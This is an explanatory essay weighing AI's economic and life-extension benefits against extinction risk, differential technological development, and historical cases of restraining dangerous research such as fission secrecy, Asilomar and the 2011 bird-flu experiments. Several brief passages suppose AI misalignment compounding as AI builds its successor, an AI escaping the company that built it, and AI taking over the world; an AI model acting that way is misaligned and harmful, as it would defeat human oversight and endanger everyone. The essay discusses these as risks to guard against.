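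The two dangers are connected, because an AI that helps to build its successor might pass on its flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as AI improves itself, until people lose control. Anthropic has argued that the risk from automated research is very low for now, but METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's case was inadequate.

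### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) weighs the wealth that AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent (1 percent of six times consumption), so on those numbers AI is worth running.

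As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal. How soon this happens depends on *γ*, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
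|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the loss is 12 percent from the start and people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Yet with *γ* at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and no chance if it is 2 percent.

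In Jones's second model, people take a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. He also considers a "singularity", in which successful AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and a case in which it halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case. Jones doesn't report results for 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner prefer, but they can be calculated from his formula.

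| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

If *γ* is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, so even infinite consumption is worth fairly little. When *γ* is 2, a person with infinite consumption is only a sixth better off than an average American today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that improvement. The value of an extra century of life is not limited in this way, and it is easy to compare with the danger because both affect how long people live.

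Most estimates of AI risk fall in the range where these assumptions matter. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is low enough to justify the gamble in every case in the table, and Hinton's 50 percent is too high in nearly all of them. Ord's 10 percent is about the break-even point when *γ* is 1.5 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, but well below the break-even point if AI does.

In this model, caring more about the future makes people more cautious if lives don't get longer, but if they do, it makes people accept even a 90 percent chance of extinction. Jones gives a simpler example of why this can happen. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the world eventually has twice as many people. Someone who wants as many good years of life in total as possible would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for that.

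Jones's calculation is less convincing than it looks. It compares using AI now with never using it, and assumes that people would otherwise never live longer. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within a century anyway, refusing the gamble would delay those longer lives by at most a century. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which Parfit would have rejected. Jones points out that many people would reject it too, and that it may be best to wait if AI can be made safer.

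### Why another model gives a much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result with similar methods. In their main case, *γ* is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent. They find that AI is worth developing only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit is about 45 percent when *γ* is 1 and about 0.001 percent when *γ* is 2.

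The low limit depends on a questionable assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Welfare would then already be at 99.5 percent of its highest possible level, so AI could improve it very little. A year of life would also be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value for a year of life, their method gives a limit of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

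Their conclusion about spending on safety is much less sensitive to their assumptions. Even when *γ* is 1, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value for a year of life, the figure would still be about 80 percent. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the AI would make people so rich that after ten years they could give up four-fifths of their consumption and still consume more than they do today.

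Actual spending is far below this. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the company counts work as capability work if it helps safety and capability equally.

### Launch now or wait?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is the welfare of people already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch would then raise their life expectancy as long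 as the chance that it killed everyone was below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting could be better still if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, although some people would die before the launch. Bostrom finds that if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is more than nine years. If the risk instead halves each year, the first wait lengthens to 2.6 years and the second shortens to 3.9. If safety research makes no progress, people should launch at once even at a 95 percent risk, because more of them would die of other causes during a delay that made the launch no safer.

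This model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It uses a constant death rate, under which about 2.5 percent of the people now alive die in the first year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real rate is about 0.8 percent, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the best wait in the first example would be about 11 years instead of eight months. In practice it would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

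Bostrom favors developing superintelligent AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

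A pause can also be the best choice in Jones's framework. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing to make AI safer, and after its code was corrected in 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

The case for building superintelligence quickly depends heavily on leaving out future people. Bostrom doesn't try to find the launch date that would minimize existential risk, and he notes that if all possible future people count, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile. An 80-year-old who cares only about staying alive has a good reason to want superintelligence soon, but someone who cares equally about everyone who might live over the next billion years has almost no reason to mind a ten-year delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely.

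### When does delay make humanity safer?

People who care about future generations might still want superintelligence soon, because it could end other dangers. A well-behaved superintelligence might design vaccines against any new virus or help to prevent a nuclear war. If so, developing it earlier would shorten the time people are exposed to those dangers.

Suppose an AI launched now would cause extinction with probability *P*, and another year of safety work would lower that by *d*. Let *δ* be the chance that something else causes extinction during the year, and assume that a successful launch would end all such risks. Delay then lowers total risk if, approximately,

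*d* > *δ* × (1 − *P*)

The last term is there because a launch protects people from other dangers only if the AI itself doesn't kill them.

Researchers have used this kind of comparison to argue both for and against faster AI. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, made the comparison for the group that became Open Philanthropy, using a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The median participant gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and other causes a combined 14 percent. Spread evenly over the years, the other risks came to about 0.16 percentage points a year. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay would reduce that risk by only about 0.125 points, less than the other risks would add, so faster AI would be safer.

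*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) favors delaying superintelligent AI when it is a larger danger than other existential risks. Its guess is that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics comes to only about 0.03 percentage points a year.

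Both calculations rely on a guess about how much safer AI becomes with each year of research, but estimates of the other dangers largely determine how high *d* has to be. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.001 percentage points a year. If those are the main dangers besides AI, delaying AI by a year would make humanity safer if it reduced the 0.38 percent risk they assign to AI by even one part in 300. On these forecasts, the danger of extinction from other causes is a poor reason to hurry AI development.

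### Which comes first, the danger or the defense?

The calculation so far has used a fixed number for the yearly danger from other causes. But AI that can do research would also make dangerous biology arrive sooner, possibly before any AI was powerful enough to protect people. Bostrom accepts that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping more people make biological weapons.

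In a made-up example, a biological technology that could end civilization is due in year 20, and a superintelligence that could protect everyone is due in year 30.

| What changes | Danger begins | Protection arrives | Years of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 |
| Biology goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 |
| AI goes twice as fast | Year 20 | Year 15 | None |
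| AI goes twice as fast and doubles the speed of biology | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |
| The same, with a 10-year pause before superintelligence | Year 10 | Year 25 | 15 |

Clancy's philanthropist, whose grants speed up biology by a year but not AI, creates a milder version of the second case. If superintelligence would arrive before the dangerous biology even with the grants, they would add no danger. So the order in which the two technologies arrive matters more than the date of either one.

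The fourth case is more realistic than the third, because an AI would probably be good at biology well before it could protect the whole world. Advocates of fast AI often have the third in mind. The dangerous period in the fourth case is still half as long as in the first, so the fourth is safer than the first only if AI less than doubles the yearly danger during that period. AI could more than double it by giving many more people the ability to attack.

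The final row shows how pausing late adds risk. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, ten extra years of danger would add about one percentage point. The pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from the AI itself by more than that. An earlier pause, before AI had sped up biology, would add less risk, but Bostrom thinks each year of it would improve safety less, because researchers wouldn't yet have the finished system to study.

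Protection may also arrive later than superintelligence. An AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and agree to take it. If vaccines weren't enough, the AI or a government would have to control who could do biology, which would require much of the surveillance that makes Bostrom's solutions to a vulnerable world unattractive. Beckstead adds that nuclear weapons could remain very destructive even in a world with advanced AI.

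### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. This is a reason to expect slower effects than these models assume, though the researchers call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

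If they are right, the benefits in Jones's models are too large. With *γ* at 1.5 and unchanged life expectancy, if slow adoption held growth to 4 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would fall from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. A slower start to the benefits would lower it further.

Slow institutions wouldn't delay AI's dangers as much as its benefits. A hospital may need ten years to change how it treats patients, but a terrorist could use an AI's advice without waiting for any institution to adopt the technology. An AI could also escape from the company that built it before most businesses had found a use for it. But taking over the world would require power outside a computer, and slow adoption would give people more time to notice problems and limit what AI controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge governments and other institutions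 to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Clean air and good disease surveillance would help whether a dangerous virus came from a person, a laboratory accident or an AI.

### Can science funders change AI's course?

Public and charitable funders once had a large influence on AI. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004, when few companies were interested, and that line of research led to today's AI systems. Now companies have far more computing power than any university, and a slightly larger budget for ordinary science would barely change when superintelligence arrives.

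Even the companies may find it hard to slow down alone. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development but disagreed about how to do it. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules that month.

Funders have much more influence over AI safety research than over research that makes AI more capable, because the safety field is so small. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. Another $50 million would have doubled spending on safety but hardly changed spending on capabilities. Safety spending has grown since then, so the same money would now make less difference, but probably still far more than it would in capabilities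 research.

AI also changes what a funder can expect from the rest of science. Suppose a grant would make a new drug available in year 24 instead of year 25, but a superintelligence that could discover the drug immediately will arrive in year 15. If people could start using the AI's version before year 24, the grant would not help patients. If the same grant also brought a dangerous biological tool forward from year 12 to year 11, people would face an extra year of danger. If superintelligence were 60 years away, patients would benefit from the drug for decades before superintelligence arrived. The sooner a funder expects superintelligence, the weaker the case for speeding up research whose benefits are decades away, and the stronger the case for protections that people can use before it arrives.

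## Can dangerous research be told apart from useful research in advance?

Speeding up protective research and holding back dangerous research works only if people can tell them apart before seeing the results. This is easy for some projects, such as developing a better disease sensor or a new nerve gas. It is much harder for basic research into how viruses or atoms behave, which might lead to both a treatment and a weapon.

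### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, partly because he doubted that bans would work. He thought somebody would probably develop any technology that could make a lot of money, whatever governments decided. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-damaging chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the ban covered tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Governments and funders could still influence how fast different technologies advanced, and perhaps which arrived first. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* notes that Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing down all technology.

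*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea in more detail, separating technologies that increase a particular risk from defensive, safety and substitute technologies, which reduce it. Sandberg, a co-author, explains the differences in his own chapter (in *Differential Technology Development*).

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
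| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes it worse | A technique that makes a virus more contagious |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | A vaccine, or an early alarm for new viruses |
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | An electronic lock on a nuclear weapon |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

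Early detection can help a lot because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a city that finds a new virus in its wastewater two weeks sooner finds the outbreak when it is about one twenty-fifth as large. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would protect people even from members that don't exist yet, so researchers could start work without knowing what an attacker might make.

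Using a different method can make protective work safer. Some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, to stop diseases before they reach people. Sandberg warns that such a vaccine is also a biosecurity risk, and suggests delivering it without a virus. That would probably cost more, because people would have to deliver the vaccine to each animal.

Clean energy is the main precedent. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about a tenth as much. Subsidies paid for many of the early doublings, and cheap panels can now replace coal even in countries that would never have agreed to ban it. But people already knew coal was harmful when they spent most of this money, so solar power is good evidence that funders can change which technology wins, but not that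 they can spot a danger before it appears. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a later version of the 2022 paper, claims only that foreseeing effects and changing the timing are both "sometimes viable".

Inventing a protection also doesn't guarantee people will use it. American officers resented the locks on nuclear weapons, and Sandberg reports that they may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

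### The lions and the lambs

Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that industry had once eased the strains of progress by spreading over a larger area, but that the world was running out of room as the effects of new technologies began to reach the whole planet. He called suppressing the most dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution".

Von Neumann did not think a ban on dangerous technology would work, partly because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He had worked on nuclear weapons and had seen governments try to keep military science apart from the rest. He thought they succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time, which can be long enough to win an arms race, but a ban would need a lasting separation. Every country would also have a reason to cheat, because the forbidden technique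 would be a short step from a permitted one and might win a war. Only a world authority could enforce the ban, and a world able to create that authority would already have solved the problems that made the ban necessary. His most important reason was that a ban would go against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He doubted that people would accept one unless the disasters they feared had already happened. He thought the only option left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

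With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, which fits his estimate well. Other secrets have lasted longer. Sandberg cites evidence that American secrecy orders on patents kept inventions out of public use, and that fewer people built on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders. But the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code.

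Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. If transformative AI has a 1.6 percent chance of arriving each year, as in his model, a five-year delay has only an 8 percent chance of lasting until it arrives, compared with 41 percent if the yearly chance is 10 percent. The delay helps only if AI then provides a defense, and AI might instead help people discover the secret sooner.

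Von Neumann's argument is also much stronger against banning dangerous technologies than against the other half of Bostrom's proposal, which is to speed up protective ones. A ban can fail because of one laboratory. Vaccine research doesn't require worldwide enforcement, because it needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each independently have a 20 percent chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. The same effect produces the unilateralist's curse when the project is harmful. Some of what vaccine researchers learn may still help an attacker.

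### Will everything be invented anyway?

Bostrom calls the inevitability argument the technological completion conjecture. As Sandberg quotes it, the conjecture is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide. If so, refusing to develop a weapon only leaves it for somebody else to develop.

The EA Forum's *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's answer that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating machine suggests that an invention can also go unbuilt for more than a century after it becomes possible. Babbage, an English mathematician, designed it in the nineteenth century, and Sandberg notes that workshops of the time could probably have made the parts, but engineers only built most of it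 in 1991. The example still fits the conjecture, since the machine was eventually built.

The order of inventions can matter even if all of them are inevitable. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Vaccines might have prevented the epidemics that killed millions in the Americas if they had come first and Europeans had been willing to share them. If people had settled other planets before inventing nuclear weapons, a nuclear war would have been less likely to end the species.

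Computer scientists expect powerful quantum computers to break most of the encryption that protects today's messages, so they have designed new methods and are replacing the old ones before those computers exist. They could do this because they knew exactly what the danger was. Even so, a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once the computers arrive, so each year of delay exposes more secrets.

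Making discoveries in a better order helps much less when no defense is possible. If there were a way for anyone to make a nuclear weapon from household materials, discovering it ten years later would give people ten more years of safety, but the danger afterward would be the same unless they used the time to change how the world was governed.

### What people foresaw and what they missed

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that didn't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. The censors were looking for military uses, but much of the danger depended on better computers, which engineers needed to turn the equations into an aircraft and to keep its awkward shape stable in flight.

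People recognized the danger of nuclear physics much earlier. Sandberg argues that nuclear weapons could be foreseen long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. That same year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine".

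A weapon is easier to foresee than the research that will make it possible. Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons but didn't know which element would sustain the chain reaction they needed. The chemists who split uranium in 1938 were studying the effects of bombarding it with neutrons and didn't expect it to break apart. A funder who wanted to prevent nuclear weapons would have had little reason to pick out their experiment from many others like it.

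Protective research can give someone the means to do harm. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reported that software they used to avoid toxic medicines could also propose poisons. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them, and they admitted that they had not thought about this kind of misuse before.

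Substitutes can cause harm too. The gases that damaged the ozone layer had replaced more dangerous refrigerants, such as ammonia. Many of their replacements don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Sandberg expects danger to be easiest to predict when it comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. A more contagious virus meets the first condition because its contagiousness makes it dangerous, but Ufimtsev's equations did not meet it. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to study crashes and add seat belts and airbags, whereas a self-spreading organism might spread too fast for anyone to learn from it.

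### Does prediction get easier closer to use?

By the time people understand a technology's risks, they often can't do much about them. This can happen even in applied research, where risks might seem easier to predict because researchers usually know what they are trying to make. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the best-known statement of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, to David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people could still change it but don't know enough to see why they should. By the time they do, companies, laws and habits have grown up around it, making it hard to change.

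The percentages in this table are invented, but they show why the best time to intervene may be somewhere in the middle.

| Stage | Chance of recognizing the danger | Chance of still being able to prevent it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic discovery | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Working prototype | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Widespread use | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Whether research is basic or applied is only a rough guide to how risky it is. An experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous has an obvious risk, even though it may be basic science. A new programming language is an applied technology, but nobody can list all its future uses. *Value Conflicts in Designing for Safety*, which is about chemicals, recommends looking at a technology's stage of development and whether its risks are known, instead of relying on the labels "basic" and "applied".

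Deliberate misuse is also harder to predict than accidents. *Security-by-Experiment* observes that designers can't identify every problem in advance, so society partly learns about new technologies by using them. Trials can reveal how often a machine breaks, but they reveal much less about what an attacker will do, because an attacker can wait until the trial is over and choose the weakest point.

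Funders and journals ask reviewers to look for dual-use work, but there is very little evidence about how often the reviewers are right. Their accuracy is hard to measure because misuse may come decades later and nobody learns what a blocked project would have led to. The Soviet censors are a single case, which people remember because the censors were wrong. Even good reviewers would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and reviewers flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the rest. They would flag 9 dangerous proposals and about 500 harmless ones. Their flags might help choose which proposals deserve a closer look, but would be a poor basis for bans.

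In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to show in advance where the dangers lie. Such a map might have helped the Soviet censors see how radar and computing would combine. But a good enough map would be an information hazard, because an attacker could use it too.

### Who counts as the defender?

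Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is defined well enough to guide funding. People often summarize it as favoring defense over offense, and he finds that thoughtful people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and strike back could kill millions, yet its purpose is to prevent the first attack. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments power over users' thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to everyone else, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall.

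Blocking some sunlight to cool the planet is another disputed case. Some people see it as protection against climate change, while Nielsen cites warnings that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* groups it with advanced AI as a technology that might prevent one catastrophe and cause a worse one.

Bostrom's 2002 examples of protective technologies, which included superintelligence and surveillance, support the criticism. Nielsen disagrees about surveillance, and suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether opinions change with the danger being discussed. In 2002 many people were worried about nanotechnology, and superintelligence looked like a defense against it.

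Sandberg is more hopeful, because he thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good. That seems true of seat belts and fireproof buildings, and Nielsen agrees that the effects of existing technologies are often reasonably clear. It is less true of missile shields, because a rival government may build more missiles to overcome them. Protections against nature and accidents are therefore easier to recognize than protections against people who can respond.

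Nielsen also objects that the idea relies on more technology to fix the problems technology causes, which gives more power to the people who build it, and that Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined people. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups keep reassessing which work is protective, since the answer can change.

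Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to deal with the problem of power in his essay "My Techno-Optimism" (2023). He wants to speed up defenses that people can use without first letting some authority decide who the villains are. He calls this approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His examples include secure software, infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, and clean indoor air. An air filter protects everyone in the room and is of little use to a dictator.

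Buterin also distinguishes between defending computers and defending people against false information. Most people can agree on who is attacking a bank's computers, but they often disagree about which claims are false, so a defense against misinformation is much easier to turn into censorship. He therefore prefers tools that let people with different politics check claims together.

D/acc is a good guide to what to build, but it is less useful against dangers that decentralized defenses can't stop. Buterin accepts that superintelligent AI may be one of these dangers. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. That would give people more time to prepare, but it would require the kind of central control that d/acc tries to avoid.

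### Does AI safety research speed up AI?

Training AI on human feedback is the best-known example of safety work that also made AI more useful. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step toward AI that does what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The company used the method in ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success attracted enormous investment in AI.

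Nielsen and others argue that some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. Christiano argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden what AI could do, so progress might have been slower at first but more sudden later. Critics answer that a slower start would have given safety researchers and governments more time. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without RLHF.

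AI companies add that they need to build powerful systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen accepts this if the goal is to make one particular system safe. But he thinks building such systems also leads to powerful systems that nobody has made safe, because other people can later build something similar without the same care.

A project helps if it speeds up the methods for controlling dangerous AI more than it speeds up the AI itself. Suppose dangerous AI is due in ten years and the methods needed to control it in twelve, leaving two years of danger. A project that brings the methods forward by a year and the AI forward by three months shortens the dangerous period from 24 months to 15. If it brings both forward by a year, the dangerous period stays the same length. Bostrom would call such a project "neutral", but governments would still have a year less to prepare. Anyone judging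 a real project would have to estimate both effects, and people who want to work on AI anyway have an incentive to underestimate how much they speed it up.

### What would be left over?

Even if funders could separate the protective parts of progress from the rest, they would still have to decide what to do about the rest. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warned that if progress as a whole were harmful, the other parts would be even more harmful. Suppose that bringing all progress forward by a year would do 2 points of harm, while bringing only the protective parts forward would do 3 points of good. If the effects simply add up, bringing everything else forward would do 5 points of harm.

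In that case, Ord thinks moral progress and better institutions might be the parts worth speeding up, and there might even be a case for delaying science, technology and economic growth.

Protective research depends on other research, and the subtraction doesn't account for this. Vaccine researchers rely on general biology, and the people who build disease sensors rely on cheap electronics and on a society rich enough to buy the sensors. A funder who held back everything except protective research would therefore lose some of the 3 points as well. The size of the loss depends on how much the protections need the other research, and they probably need a lot of general biology.

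## What happened when dangerous research was restrained?

If some research would do more harm than good, the obvious remedy is to hold it back. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission in 1939, biologists with genetic engineering in 1974 and influenza researchers with altered bird flu viruses in 2012. Governments have since become more involved, and in 2026 the United States stopped funding some kinds of biological research.

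### The physicists' secret

News that scientists had split the uranium atom reached New York in January 1939, and Leo Szilard immediately wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that when Szilard suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would work.

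In March, groups in New York and Paris independently found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The New York group agreed to hold back its papers. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support. The plan then depended on Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group and had already published its first result.

Joliot refused to join. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he doubted that everyone would honor a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also led the French to think that the discovery was already public in America. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. The estimate was too high, but it prompted official research programs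 in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Secrecy came a year later, when Germany was conquering France. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists, with no government involvement, released the harmless papers and held back the rest. It promised to publish those later under their original dates so that the scientists would still get credit.

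One of the unpublished results was Fermi and a student's finding that graphite, a common material, would work well in a reactor. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much rarer and which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though Germany also spent far less on nuclear research than the United States did.

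The censorship didn't catch everything. In June 1940 an American journal printed a discovery that was an important step toward a bomb, because the scientists who made it hadn't seen the connection. The absence of papers could also reveal the secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

Breit's committee stopped publication, but research continued in secret until the United States had a bomb. This is good evidence that a small group of scientists can keep a secret from an enemy in wartime, but not that they will give up a weapon.

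### Asilomar

Biologists went further than the physicists and stopped doing some experiments. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments of this kind until they could meet to discuss the risks. Nobody had been hurt, and Berg later recalled that there was no evidence to show whether the experiments were dangerous or safe.

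Sundaram (2023) reports in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that scientists kept to the moratorium, as far as anyone can tell. It ended after about seven months, when around 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if riskier experiments took place in more secure laboratories and used organisms less able to survive outside. They also agreed to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment, including some with DNA from dangerous pathogens.

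These recommendations became the basis of rules at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and of similar rules in other countries. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the NIH rules, which were nearly 50 years old, with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but require less paperwork for low-risk work.

The moratorium itself did little harm, but the rules that followed delayed some useful research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory, because the rules required a more secure laboratory than it could get at home. A competing team working with the new company Genentech used DNA built from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first. The dangers that biologists had feared didn't appear,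 and NIH gradually relaxed the rules.

Critics suspected that the scientists at Asilomar had acted partly to head off stricter laws. The conference included only a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and the organizers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had treated the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution. This narrow focus probably made agreement easier, since everyone present wanted to prevent accidents, but it meant that the conference did nothing about deliberate harm.

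### The altered influenza viruses

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in the United States and Japan, had done a different experiment with a similar result. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the American government had funded the work. Both scientists hoped their research would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature.

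A government advisory board first recommended publishing the two papers without some details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that this compromise proved unworkable and that the board had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 it approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

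Influenza researchers had meanwhile announced a pause in such experiments. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* notes that they originally planned to stop for 60 days. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed only in January 2013, shortly before the government issued new rules.

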